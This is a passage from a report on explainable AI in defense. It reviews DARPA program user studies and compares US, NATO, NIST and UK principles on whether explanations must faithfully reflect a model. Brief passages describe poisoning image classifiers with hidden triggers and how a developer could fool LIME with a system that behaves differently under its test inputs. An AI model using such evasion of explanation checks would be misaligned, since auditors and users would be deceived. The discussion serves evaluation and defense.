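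Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, examined 97 papers that included user studies. They separated subjective understanding, which users report, from objective understanding, which researchers test with tasks such as predicting the model's output. Explanations improved subjective understanding but had mixed effects on objective understanding. A program that relied on the satisfaction scale alone could therefore overestimate what its users had learned.

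The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, looked at how researchers evaluate explanations in recommendation systems. Its 2025 study, *Putting Explainable AI to the Test*, found five approaches: case studies, comparative evaluations, parameter tuning, surveys and operational evaluations. In the papers CSET reviewed, researchers strongly favored testing "correctness" (whether developers had built a system to the researchers' specifications) over "effectiveness" (whether it worked as intended in the real world).

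DARPA put more weight on effectiveness, so it avoided the imbalance that CSET describes. But an explanation can be correct in CSET's sense without being faithful to the model. If the specification for the aircraft classifier requires only a fluent sentence and a highlighted region for every output, the false explanation meets it. A correctness test would catch the error only if the specification also required the explanation to match the model. CSET also found that researchers do not clearly distinguish explainability from interpretability and describe both in varying ways, which makes it harder to know what a specification requires.

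CSET advises policymakers to invest in standards for AI safety evaluations and in people who can judge whether those evaluations work. Hoffman and colleagues left policymakers a similar task in 2018. Their guide explains how to measure satisfaction, understanding and performance but does not set a passing score for any of them, since in their view such thresholds "come from policy". They compared this to surgery, where a 90% success rate might be poor for a routine wrist operation and extraordinary for a spinal one.

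## What the user studies found

About 12,700 people took part in the XAI program's user studies. According to Turek, 10,800 of them worked through an experiment unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video call. These are large numbers for a field in which most papers report no user study. But probably few of the unsupervised participants, who made up about 85% of the total, were analysts or operators of the kind DARPA had in mind.

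### The program's own conclusions

Turek lists six takeaways from the studies:

- Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that only gave decisions.
- Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for them to help.
- They helped more when the AI was wrong, and were especially valuable in unusual cases.
- The mental effort of interpreting an explanation could hinder performance.
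- Results on a measure could change over time.
- Letting users give the system advice raised their trust significantly more than explanations alone.

Turek cites a May 2019 report on the program's first phase, so some of these conclusions may not reflect the later experiments.

The finding about preference is the least informative, since people may ask for explanations and then ignore them. *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (Mohseni, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier research in which a large majority of survey respondents wanted a news recommender to explain its choices. When the researchers added explanations, readers did not open them.

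The finding about wrong outputs makes sense arithmetically. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100 and its user would accept every output if there were no explanations. Perfect explanations can improve only 10 of the user's decisions, while confusing ones could spoil any of the other 90. An experiment with typical cases may therefore find little benefit even if the explanations expose errors well.

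Looking back on Charles River Analytics' work for the program, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) similarly concluded that explanations need to be highly tailored to the situation in which people use them.

None of Turek's takeaways is about whether the explanations were faithful. Judging that requires looking at how individual teams produced the explanations they tested.

### Reward bars and saliency maps in a strategy game

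The reward bars in Oregon State's tank game showed the predicted rewards that the agent added up to choose which quadrant to attack. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested whether these bars helped people who knew little about AI. They recruited 124 people at the university, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. Most participants had experience with strategy games.

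One group saw the reward bars, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both, and a control group saw only the game and the agent's actions. To make the maps, the researchers changed one property of the game's objects at a time, for example by turning an enemy into a friend or changing an object's health by 30%. The map was brighter where the change had a larger effect on a predicted reward. Participants heard a looser description, that the maps were like where the AI's "eyeballs" fall.

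Each participant worked through 14 decisions in a two-hour session. They predicted which quadrant the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions against a list of facts about the agent, such as its goal of maximizing its score. A plausible but false description would therefore have lost marks.

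The group with both types of explanation scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005), but neither type alone produced a significant improvement. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who saw reward bars did significantly better than people who did not (p = 0.012), while the benefit of saliency maps was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

The reward bars also exposed a flaw in the agent's predictions. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked friendly units because it was trying random actions, and it had learned to predict penalties for doing so. After training, it attacked them only when it had no other option, but its predictions still included those penalties. Only eight participants noticed this, and all eight had seen the bars. The bars revealed the flaw because they showed the agent's actual predictions, including the mistaken ones. An explainer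 trained on sensible human accounts of the game might have hidden it.

The results for prediction were much less consistent. At four of the decision points, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly, so explanations could add little. At two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than random guessing among the four quadrants. This qualifies the program's finding about difficulty, because explanations can fail to help both when a task is too easy and when it is so counterintuitive that the explanations people have seen do not prepare them for it.

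At three more decision points, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. Some participants with both explanations tried to take everything into account, while people in the control group could rely on simple rules, such as expecting the agent to attack the enemy with the lowest health. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, versus 10 for the other three groups combined. Predictions did not improve over the session in any group.

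The participants who described the agent best sometimes made the worst predictions. A participant could describe the agent's general goals without being able to work out how they applied to a particular map, but DARPA's test operator needs to do both.

Dodge and colleagues, whose research had DARPA funding, wondered whether people struggled to form a coherent picture of the agent because the agent had no coherent model of the game. They tested this with 22 students, using the later agent that planned ahead. Half saw explanations that included the agent's predictions of future states, and half saw explanations without them. Of the 11 students who saw the predictions, 10 drew on the explanations when describing the AI's reasoning, making 48 such statements in total. In the other group, 5 of the 11 did so, making 20 statements. This suggests that people used the richer explanations more, but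 the study was small, and a count of statements doesn't measure how accurate their understanding was.

### Radiology residents and collapsed lungs

Rutgers tested its explanations on seven radiology residents and one medical student, as Folke, Yang and colleagues reported in *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021). The AI checked chest X-rays for pneumothorax, a leak of air around the lung. DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored the study.

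In the first part, each participant diagnosed eight X-rays and predicted the AI's diagnosis of each. Before predicting, they saw four examples from the training data, each with the correct diagnosis, the AI's diagnosis and a saliency map. The examples were always one correct detection, one correct all-clear, one false alarm and one missed case. Participants then saw the saliency map for the X-ray they were assessing and made their prediction.

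Participants correctly predicted the AI's diagnosis in six out of eight cases on average. The AI was wrong in half of the cases, so someone who diagnosed every X-ray perfectly and assumed that the AI agreed would have scored only four. The participants' predictions also tracked the AI's diagnoses when the researchers accounted for their own diagnoses of the X-rays. Turek reports that participants were better at predicting the AI's diagnoses than at identifying the condition.

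However, the saliency maps made this task easier than it sounds. The AI first estimated the probability that each pixel belonged to an area with pneumothorax, then based its diagnosis on how many pixels had high probabilities. The saliency map showed those probabilities. A participant could therefore see a large bright area and correctly predict "pneumothorax" without knowing what in the X-ray had led the network to mark it.

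The maps accurately represented the last step of the AI's calculation, but they did not explain the earlier steps that turned the X-ray into probabilities. If the network had learned to respond to a chest tube, which doctors use to treat pneumothorax, the map might be bright around the tube. Participants would predict the AI's output correctly, and careful ones might notice that it was relying on the tube, but the prediction score would not separate them from those who hadn't noticed.

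In the rest of the experiment, participants saw the AI's diagnosis and decided whether to certify the AI for similar images. They received examples and a saliency map in one set of cases and only a saliency map in the other.

| AI's diagnosis | Certified | Not certified | Share certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 46 | 18 | 72% |
| Wrong | 25 | 39 | 39% |

The participants certified correct diagnoses much more often than wrong ones, which is evidence of appropriate trust. But it is weak evidence that the explanations produced that trust, because the examples made no reliable difference and every set of cases included a saliency map, so there was no comparison without one. The participants mostly certified the AI when they agreed with its diagnosis, so their medical training might have produced much the same result without any explanation. In 16 of the 25 cases where they certified a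 wrong diagnosis, they gave their agreement with the AI as a reason.

Folke and colleagues concluded that the explanations helped experts predict the AI and informed their certification decisions. They acknowledged that the sample was small and that the study covered only one condition and one type of image. But nobody made predictions without explanations, which is a more serious problem for the first conclusion.

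### The robot that opens medicine bottles

The team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) compared the explanations people trusted with the parts of a robot that made it succeed. In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) used 64 human demonstrations, recorded with a force-measuring glove, to teach a robot to open medicine bottles with safety caps.

The robot had two ways of choosing its next action. A symbolic planner had learned which sequences of actions open bottles, such as grasp, push, twist and pull. A haptic (touch-based) model used the forces on the gripper to predict what a human would do next. A third program combined the two. The robot tried to open each of five bottles 31 times with each method. The combined program opened bottles significantly more often than either part alone, and the two parts did not differ significantly overall. On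 the bottle with the most complex lock, which the robot had to pinch at particular points, the haptic model did better than the symbolic planner.

The researchers then assigned 150 people at random to five groups. Everyone watched a video of the robot opening a bottle and another of it failing to open the same bottle. One group saw only the videos. The others also saw the symbolic plan, the forces on the gripper, both, or a short text at the end summarizing why the robot had succeeded or failed. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a bottle. They then watched a new attempt without any explanation and predicted the robot's next actions.

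| Explanation | Trust compared with no explanation | Prediction compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic plan | Higher | Better |
| Forces on the gripper | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Both | Higher | Better |
| Text summary | No significant difference | Better |

The parts of the robot's system that mattered most to performance did not necessarily produce the explanations people trusted most. The haptic model was essential to the robot's best results, but displaying the forces it used did not raise trust. Edmonds and colleagues suggest that this information may have been too tedious and may not have convinced people that the robot was acting rationally.

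When the combined program controls the robot, the symbolic plan only partly determines its actions, so a display of the plan alone is accurate but incomplete. Yet people who saw only that display trusted the robot about as much as people who saw both displays.

The text summary helped people predict the robot's behavior but did not raise their trust in it, so an evaluator who looked only at trust would have missed a useful explanation. Edmonds and colleagues treated accurate prediction as a second measure of trust because they reasoned that people trust a machine more when they can predict it. But the text group's results are a reason to treat prediction and trust as separate measures, since a person may correctly predict that a robot will fail.

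It is also unclear how much trust would have been appropriate. Every participant had seen one success and one failure, and the explanations did not change how often the robot succeeded. A higher rating shows that an explanation made people more confident in the robot, which the researchers set out to study, but not that their confidence was closer to the robot's real success rate.

### The car that takes advice

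Turek's takeaway about advice comes from Berkeley's research on self-driving cars. Kim, Moon and colleagues built a driving system that accepts advice such as "there is a stop sign" (*Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules*, 2020). The XAI program helped fund the work.

This system uses text in making its decisions, whereas Berkeley's earlier one generated text about decisions the controller had already made. One component describes what it detects, such as a red light. Another turns the description into a command, such as to stop, which the controller uses to plan the car's path. A user can replace the description with advice, and the change passes through to the controller.

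Kim and colleagues tested the system in a driving simulator. It failed to stop at red lights in heavy rain and at stop markings on the road. Its failure rate fell when it received advice about the light or the sign.

They then recruited 20 people online who knew US driving rules. Ten watched the car without explanations. The other ten watched it with attention maps and written explanations, then watched it before and after it received advice. Both groups rated their trust from 1 to 5. The researchers reported that explanations raised trust slightly and advice raised it significantly.

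This is thin support for a general conclusion. The comparison between explanations and no explanations involves two different groups of ten people. The comparison between explanations and advice involves the same ten people, who always saw the advice last. They also saw the car drive better after receiving advice. People would reasonably trust a car more after it stopped at a light it had previously run, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of being able to give advice from the effect of safer driving.

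However, the advice did test part of the explanation. Replacing the written description with a correct one lowered the failure rate, which is evidence that the text helped to control the car. This evidence came from the simulator, not from the trust ratings.

### Explanations for a fake-news detector

Texas A&M's study addressed overreliance directly. Mohseni and colleagues built a website where people reviewed news headlines and decided whether to share each story, report it as fake or skip it. An AI assistant could estimate whether the headline was true. The researchers tested the site with members of the public in several online experiments.

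The assistant combined four classifiers and was right about 74% of the time on test data, so users often had good reason to overrule it. In the baseline condition, people worked without AI. In another, they saw the assistant's prediction and its confidence. Three further conditions added explanations. The first highlighted the words the classifiers weighted most heavily, the second showed how much each related article and its source had counted toward the prediction, and the third showed both.

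Explanations did not improve people's performance at the task, but Mohseni and colleagues found that the explanations helped people form appropriate mental models of the different versions of the assistant and adjust their trust to its limitations. If so, the explanations did what DARPA wanted for trust without improving decisions. This may be because knowing that an assistant is unreliable does not tell a reader whether a particular story is true.

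The faithfulness of these explanations is harder to judge than in the other studies. The highlighted words came from attention weights, and some of the information about articles and sources came from mimic learning, so neither necessarily showed what drove the prediction. If the assistant highlighted "the" and "on" in a headline, a reader might trust it less. That would be the right response if the classifier relied on those words, but a mistake if the classifier was good and the explanation was wrong. The researchers cite another study in which users could lose trust in an AI after seeing low-fidelity explanations, which shows that inaccurate explanations do not always increase trust.

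The table compares the five studies.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Comparison without explanations | Connection between explanation and system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon State's tank game | Descriptions of the agent; prediction | Yes | The agent chose by adding up the numbers in the bars |
| Rutgers's chest X-rays | Prediction; certification | No | The maps displayed probabilities from which the AI made its diagnosis |
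| UCLA's medicine bottles | Trust; prediction | Yes | The displays showed the robot's plan and the forces it sensed |
| Berkeley's driving system | Trust | Yes, with different people | The text influenced the controller |
| Texas A&M's fake-news detector | Task performance; mental models; trust | Yes | Uncertain |

In the first four studies, how the system worked gave good reason to think the explanations were at least partly faithful. This is better than one would expect from the program's formal measures. But none of the five studies compared a faithful explanation with a false one, so they cannot show whether users would have noticed the difference. The experiment in which law students approved a biased bail model suggests that users often would not have.

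### Explanations compared with the AI's answer alone

A study that compares people who have an explained AI with people who have no AI can make explanations look more useful than they are, because any improvement might come from the AI's answer rather than the explanation. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) separated the effect of the explanation from the effect of the answer. The Army Research Laboratory funded the work, and two of the researchers worked at the University of Texas at Dallas.

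The researchers paid 300 people on Mechanical Turk to make 50 decisions each. Half judged from census data whether a person had a high income. The rest judged whether a defendant would reoffend, using records of people the COMPAS system had scored. Within each half, 50 people received no AI help, 50 saw an AI's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with an explanation. After each decision, all participants learned whether they had been right.

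The explanation was an "anchor", a rule that should be enough to determine the AI's prediction regardless of the other features. For example, an anchor might be that the defendant has many prior offenses and is under 25. If the rule is good, changing the defendant's sex or the seriousness of the charge will rarely change the prediction. The method therefore includes a check of each rule against the model's predictions. The researchers chose it partly because earlier research had found that people could use its rules accurately.

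On the census task, people who saw the AI's prediction were significantly more accurate than people without it. People who also saw an explanation were more accurate than the group without AI, but not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, where the AI was right only about 69% of the time, neither the prediction nor the explanation made a significant difference. Alufaisan and colleagues noted that without the prediction-only group, they might have wrongly concluded that explanations improved decisions.

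Explanations also did not make people better at spotting the AI's mistakes. People followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but explanations did not significantly change this difference. Of the 100 people who saw only predictions, 10 were more accurate than the AI they were using, compared with 4 of the 100 who saw explanations. These numbers are too small to show that explanations made it harder to outperform the AI, but they do not support the program's finding that explanations help more when the AI is wrong.

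People's accounts of their own strategies were also misleading. Among those who had an AI and described how they made decisions, 80 mentioned only the data, 39 mentioned both the data and the AI, and 16 said they relied mainly on the AI. Yet the AI's accuracy was the strongest predictor of their own accuracy. People may not know how much an AI influences them, which is another reason not to rely on questionnaires to measure its effect.

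This experiment used ordinary people making quick decisions, and the median time for the whole task, including practice, was 18 minutes. Professionals might use explanations differently. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe a study in which fraud analysts decided whether online purchases were fraudulent. The researchers tested three popular methods, including LIME, for showing which features of a purchase had influenced the AI's score. None of them improved the analysts' decisions compared with seeing the score alone. This study is closer to the work of DARPA's intelligence analyst than a test on Mechanical Turk is, because real analysts judged records of real transactions for which the researchers knew the correct answers.

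In another study that Chen and Talwalkar describe, explanations made decisions worse. With an expert's help, the researchers designed a simpler version of the task conference organizers face when they match each submitted paper to a suitable reviewer. People who saw highlights from popular explanation methods made significantly worse decisions than people without them, though most thought the highlights were useful. The highlights missed important phrases, including the one that distinguished the right match from the alternatives.

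The researchers then highlighted phrases that were similar in the two documents. People did better with these highlights than with the standard explanations or no explanation. But the highlights did not explain the AI, because they came from the documents and not from the model. Information can therefore help a user without explaining the model. The anchors helped no one, even though they could describe the model reasonably well.

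Studies of this kind disagree about whether explanations improve people's decisions. Alufaisan and colleagues found two earlier experiments in which explanations helped more than the AI's prediction alone. People judged the fat content of food from pictures in one and whether hotel reviews were genuine in the other. In the studies that found no benefit, or even harm, people made judgments about reoffending, loans, house prices and incomes. The researchers suggested that explanations may help only when the material is intuitive. A person can look at a highlighted piece of cheese and judge whether it is fatty, but has no similar way to check that a certain age and occupation imply a high income.

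Users can only partly check an explanation, even when the material is intuitive. The aircraft analyst could confirm that the wings were there but not that the network had used them.

According to Cau (2025), researchers still debate whether explanations improve accuracy and appropriate reliance, and studies of people making decisions with AI rarely measure mental effort. That makes it hard to test the program's conclusion that the effort of interpreting an explanation can cancel its benefit. Alufaisan and colleagues cite some support for this conclusion from outside the program, an experiment in which explanations overloaded people with information and made them less able to detect the AI's mistakes.

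### When explanations did help

The program's strongest evidence that people can use explanations well comes from a later Oregon State experiment, in which Dodge and colleagues gave participants a procedure for using them. They adapted it from the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from an exercise.

For each decision under review, a person says what they expect the AI to do, watches what it does, uses the explanation to work out why, and writes down what they learned. At the end, they draw lessons from all the decisions together. The researchers asked for a prediction before showing the explanation so that people would think about what the AI should do instead of going along with whatever it did.

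The participants had experience with strategy games but no background in AI. They looked for flaws in the reasoning of the agent that planned ahead, and the researchers knew of 10 that had arisen naturally. Everyone had the same explanations, but only some used the review procedure. Those who did reported 13.2 problems on average, compared with 6.3 for the others (p < 0.0001). They also found a significantly larger share of the 10 known flaws, and a significantly larger share of the problems they reported were real.

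This is a better test than a trust rating, because the researchers checked people's reports against known faults in the agent. It also used explanations drawn from the search tree that the agent used to choose its moves. But everyone had explanations, so the experiment measured the benefit of the procedure, not of the explanations. People without explanations might also have found more flaws if they had used the procedure. Because the procedure takes time, it would suit DARPA's test operator, who is deciding whether to rely on a machine in future, better than an analyst who has to get through hundreds of photographs in a shift.

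Carnegie Mellon's team had people look for sabotage in image classifiers. An attacker can "poison" a classifier by adding mislabeled pictures with a particular mark, called a trigger, to its training data. The classifier then works normally until someone shows it a picture with the trigger. Working with a program of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, the team built an interactive tool that alters pictures until the classifier gets them wrong. The alterations can resemble the hidden trigger. The user picks out a suspicious color or shape, adds it to other pictures and checks whether the classifier makes the same mistake.

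Turek reports that, as of September 2020, a person using this tool did better than automated detection systems alone, though he gives no figures. He recommends using automated systems to pick out suspicious classifiers and people to make the final decision. The task has two advantages over most others in the program: the person is looking for a specific kind of fault, and they can test each suspected trigger on the classifier itself instead of trusting the explanation.

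## What the US and NATO principles require

While DARPA's teams were running their studies, Department of Defense leaders asked the Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee that advises them, to propose ethical principles for all the department's AI systems. Over 15 months, the board consulted more than 100 experts and considered almost 200 pages of public comments. Its *AI Principles* (2019) proposed that the department's AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

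The Secretary of Defense adopted the five principles, with some changes to the wording, in a memorandum of February 21, 2020. *A Closer Look*, a notice from the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), explains that the principles apply to both combat and non-combat uses.

### Who must understand what

The Defense Innovation Board chose the word "traceable" to match the AI principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, according to the longer supporting document for the board's *AI Principles*. The United States had approved the OECD principles in May 2019. The word suggests that someone can follow an output back to its cause, but that was not the board's stated reason for choosing it. The table compares the board's wording with the adopted version, as published in the US Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence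 Ethics* (2020).

| | Board's proposal (2019) | Adopted principle (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must understand | "Technical experts" | "Relevant personnel" |
| How much | An "appropriate understanding" | An "appropriate understanding" |
| Of what | The technology, development processes and operational methods | The same |
| By what means | Transparent, auditable methods and data sources, plus design procedures and documentation | The same |
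| What has to meet the standard | The department's "AI engineering discipline" | The AI capabilities that the department develops and deploys |

Engineers' understanding of the aircraft classifier would have met the board's wording, even if the analyst who used it every day did not understand it. The adopted wording can also cover the analyst, operators and commanders. But it does not list specific roles, so an office could decide that only its engineers and testers are relevant.

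The board's reasoning supports the wider reading. Its supporting document said that commanders, operators and legal advisers need an appropriate understanding of the technologies under their authority. It likened a commander's decision to use an AI system to giving consent, which must be voluntary, intentional and informed. If a commander relied on the aircraft classifier because of its explanations about wings, the choice would be voluntary and intentional but not well informed.

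The department also changed the standard to apply to the systems themselves instead of the engineering discipline. The board's wording arguably allowed an organization with excellent engineers to field a system that nobody understood, which the adopted wording does not allow.

Neither version defines "appropriate" or mentions explanations or individual outputs. The principle still has some bearing on faithfulness, because an analyst who wrongly believes that the network looks for wings has misunderstood the technology, however confident she feels. If she counts as relevant personnel and her job requires knowing when the network will fail, her false belief means the system falls short of the principle. However, the measures the principle lists would not necessarily reveal her mistake.

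### How the board expected to trace a system

The board wanted the department's staff to receive, during development, the design documents and information about the data. It recommended datasheets, which record how and when people collected a dataset, how they cleaned and labeled it, and what uses it suits. It also mentioned model cards, which are similar summaries for trained models.

For systems already in use, the board suggested automatic probing with hypothetical cases. This could reveal bias, brittleness or a growing mismatch between the training data and the conditions of use. Staff could also review a system's performance after an operation and log who had used it and why. The board acknowledged that small devices in the field might lack the storage for such reviews.

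Probing comes closest to testing whether an explanation is faithful. If the hypothetical cases included an aircraft on grass, the network would miss it, and an engineer might discover that the network depended on runways. But the board proposed probing to check the system's performance and did not suggest comparing the results with the explanations users see. The engineer could record the miss without noticing that the analyst's screen still cited wings.

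The Software Engineering Institute's *Responsible AI* (2022), a set of slides from a federally funded research center at Carnegie Mellon, interprets the principle in much the same way. The slides list transparent methods, data transparency, auditability and clear documentation. They also call for giving people the rationale for decisions and recommendations, which goes beyond the wording of the principle. The slides are not official policy, and they do not mention checking whether a rationale is true.

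The board discussed explanations of individual recommendations under its "reliable" principle instead. It cited DARPA's program and wrote that there "may be a need" for AI that can explain the logic behind a recommendation or action. It reasoned that explanations might help people trust recommendations that are effective but look unorthodox, and might help testers verify a system.

Faithfulness matters more for the second purpose, because a tester who relies on a false explanation will check the wrong thing. The board did not make this distinction, but it argued that the level of explainability or assurance should depend on the mission and be higher when lives are at stake. The principles themselves include none of this discussion. Both versions of "reliable" require well-defined uses and testing but do not mention explanation.

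The board also recommended research to make AI results easier to reproduce, which it expected to help with the "black box" problem, people's inability to understand how a system reaches a conclusion. Reproducibility is useful to auditors, but it does not explain a system's conclusions. Two teams could train identical aircraft classifiers from the same records without either team noticing that the classifiers rely on the runway in the images.

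### NATO's version

NATO's defense ministers agreed on the alliance's first AI strategy on October 21, 2021 (NATO, 2021). It contains six principles of responsible use. Under "explainability and traceability", AI applications must be "appropriately understandable and transparent", partly through review methods, sources and procedures. According to NATO's summary of the strategy, this includes mechanisms for "verification, assessment and validation", which the alliance, its members or both can provide.

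Despite its title, the NATO principle does not mention explanations or identify who should be able to understand an application. It requires the application to be understandable, while the US principle requires personnel to actually understand it. If a country bought an application with clear manuals but never trained the unit that used it, this might satisfy NATO's principle but would be hard to reconcile with the US one.

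The US "traceable" principle lacks NATO's sentence on verification and validation. In engineering, verification usually means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. If evaluators applied these checks to explanations, they might have to compare the wing explanation with the network, and NATO's principle would be stronger than the US one. NATO requires testing for safety, security and robustness under a separate "reliability" principle, which suggests that verification and validation are meant to cover something more here. But the wording also fits checks on performance alone.

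NATO describes the principles as a baseline for more detailed practices and acknowledges that some members already had their own. Its revised strategy of July 2024 lists the same six principles by name without rewording them. The changes that affect explainability are about testing. NATO now wants key elements of an alliance-wide system for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, along with standards and assessment templates. Members' test facilities must be able to determine whether people can use an application safely and in accordance with the principles.

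A test facility would therefore have to judge whether an application was "appropriately understandable", but the strategy gives no criterion for this. NATO has also assigned its review board to develop a certification standard, but it will be a "process standard", which normally governs the steps an organization follows rather than the results it achieves.

### Complete records and false explanations

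Tracing how developers made a system is different from explaining one of its decisions. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes between explaining a system's output and explaining its process. The output is the system's result or action, such as approving a loan. The process is the design, procedures and workflow behind the system, including documentation and information about the data.

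Suppose the aircraft classifier's records are complete and accurate. The datasheet gives the source of every photograph, the model card reports the error rate, and the design file describes the component that writes the explanations. Logs record every picture, output and explanation that the analyst saw. An auditor could confirm each entry, rebuild the network and get the same outputs. The explanation on the analyst's screen would still attribute the classification to the aircraft's wings when the runway had caused it.

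The reverse can also happen. Engineers could apply RISE to an undocumented network found on an old drive, and the map might correctly mark the runway. But the map would not show who labeled the training photographs, whether the developers tested the network, or who approved its use.

Good records can still help people detect a false explanation. If the datasheet showed that nearly all the aircraft photographs came from airfields, an engineer would have reason to test the effect of runways. The design file might also include a warning that the explanations came from a component trained on human descriptions. The engineer would still have to run the test, because the records describe how the developers made the network, not which features it learned to use.

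### NIST's "explanation accuracy"

NIST's report comes much closer to requiring faithfulness. It proposes four principles for systems that are meant to be explainable:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended users can understand the explanations.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanations correctly reflect the reason for an output or the system's process.
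- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output.

Phillips and colleagues point out that an explanation can satisfy the first two principles and still misdescribe how the system produced its output. The third principle "imposes veracity on a system's explanations". Phillips and colleagues also distinguish an explanation's accuracy from a decision's accuracy. The aircraft network can correctly identify an aircraft in a picture even if its explanation misstates how it reached that result.

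The final wording is looser than the August 2020 draft, which ComplexDiscovery's *NIST Proposes Four Principles for Explainable AI Systems* reproduces. The draft called for systems to give reasons for all outputs, and for explanations to reflect how the system generated them. In the final version, a system can explain its "outcomes and/or processes", and the accuracy principle offers a similar choice. Because the report counts documentation as part of the process, a developer could arguably comply by accurately describing how the system works in general, without giving reasons for individual outputs. The explanation about wings would still fail the accuracy principle, because it gives an incorrect reason for an output.

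The report surveys ways of measuring explanation accuracy, such as deleting pixels, randomizing the model and calculating infidelity, but does not require any of them or set a passing score. Phillips and colleagues explain that researchers are still developing these measures and that different audiences need different levels of detail. For example, the alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" gives the reason to act in two words. By some measures it might not count as highly accurate, since it omits why forecasters issued the warning, but a longer message could slow people down.

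This is a good argument for allowing short explanations, but not for allowing false ones. The tornado alert leaves out details, while the wing explanation names the wrong cause. Giving both a low accuracy score would hide the difference that matters most to the analyst.

Phillips and colleagues also describe how a dishonest developer could defeat an explanation method. A developer can fool LIME, for example, by building a system that detects the altered inputs LIME uses and applies a harmless rule to them, while applying a biased rule to real cases. LIME will then report the harmless rule. Deletion and other tests that use altered inputs might be open to the same trick. If a contractor knew in advance exactly which test a military buyer would run, the buyer might also need access to the model's internals.

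### Directive 3000.09

Unlike NIST's principles, which are proposals, Directive 3000.09 is binding policy within the Department of Defense. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The department issued the current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in January 2023. It was the first major update since 2012, according to Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original.

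The directive repeats the "traceable" principle and adds a design requirement. Relevant personnel must be able to inspect and audit the technology and data behind a weapon system, and both must be "explainable by" those personnel. The word "by" means that personnel must be able to explain the technology, not that the system must explain itself to them. An engineer who can describe the aircraft network's design and the source of its photographs might satisfy this requirement without knowing about the runway.

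Other provisions require the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by showing which actions they need to take and which the system will take. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status. These requirements concern what the system is doing rather than why it is doing it.

Before the department fields a weapon that needs senior approval, officials must also verify that operators and commanders have and use training to understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of its autonomy in realistic conditions. This is close to requiring what the XAI program called a good mental model. The aircraft network's dependence on runways would be the kind of limitation operators need to know about. But the directive does not require anyone to measure what operators have learned, for example with a prediction task.

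The testing rules could also expose the network's weakness, because they require realistic tests that account for adversaries' countermeasures, which might include parking aircraft on grass. But they could not expose its false explanation, because none of the tests compares an explanation with the model.

The most promising provision for faithfulness requires the under secretary for research and engineering and the chief digital and AI officer to work together to write "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the ethical principles. These requirements could include a test of explanations, but the directive does not specify what they must contain.

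The directive also leaves out much of the AI that DARPA had in mind, because it does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons. It would not cover an analyst's stand-alone software for searching photographs, and it would cover the test operator's drone only if the drone was armed.

### The UK's "understanding" principle

Of the three defense principles, only the British one refers to outputs. The UK Ministry of Defence adopted five ethical principles in 2022, including "understanding". The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) states that relevant individuals must understand both AI systems and their outputs. If this includes understanding why the system produced an output, the analyst who attributes the network's reports to wings does not meet the standard.

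The ministry's explanation of the principle, reproduced in *The UK's AI Principles*, requires developers to build in ways of interpreting a system throughout its life. It also describes absolute transparency about every system as "neither desirable nor practicable". Military secrecy is one reason to limit transparency, but withholding an explanation from the public does not prevent giving the analyst a true one.

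The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also called JSP 936, turns the principles into instructions for ministry staff. The first part distinguishes what projects "must" do from what they "should" do, and makes compliance depend on how a system does something rather than what it does. The ministry's point is that developers can deliver the same concept well or badly. The rule also suits explanations, since two networks can give identical outputs for different reasons.

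JSP 936 is partly aspirational. Its cover note calls it an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. The preliminary guidance, available only inside the ministry, includes a template for model cards and sets of questions for checking AI systems. The second part, an ethical risk assessment toolkit, is not available to the public either, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a tool for the ministry's AI project teams. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the toolkit includes a test of explanations.

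The table shows how far each text goes toward requiring faithfulness.

| Text | Must an explanation be true to the model? | Does it specify a test of explanations? |
|---|---|---|
| US "traceable" principle (2020) | Not stated, though a false explanation can prevent the understanding it requires | No |
| NATO's "explainability and traceability" (2021) | Not stated; applications must be understandable | No; it includes verification and validation in general |
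| NATO's revised strategy (2024) | No change | No; test facilities must be able to judge compliance |
| NIST's "explanation accuracy" (2021) | Yes | It surveys several tests but requires none |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Not stated; personnel must be able to explain the technology | No; officials must write testable requirements for the principles |
| UK "understanding" principle (2022) | Not stated; relevant people must understand outputs | No |
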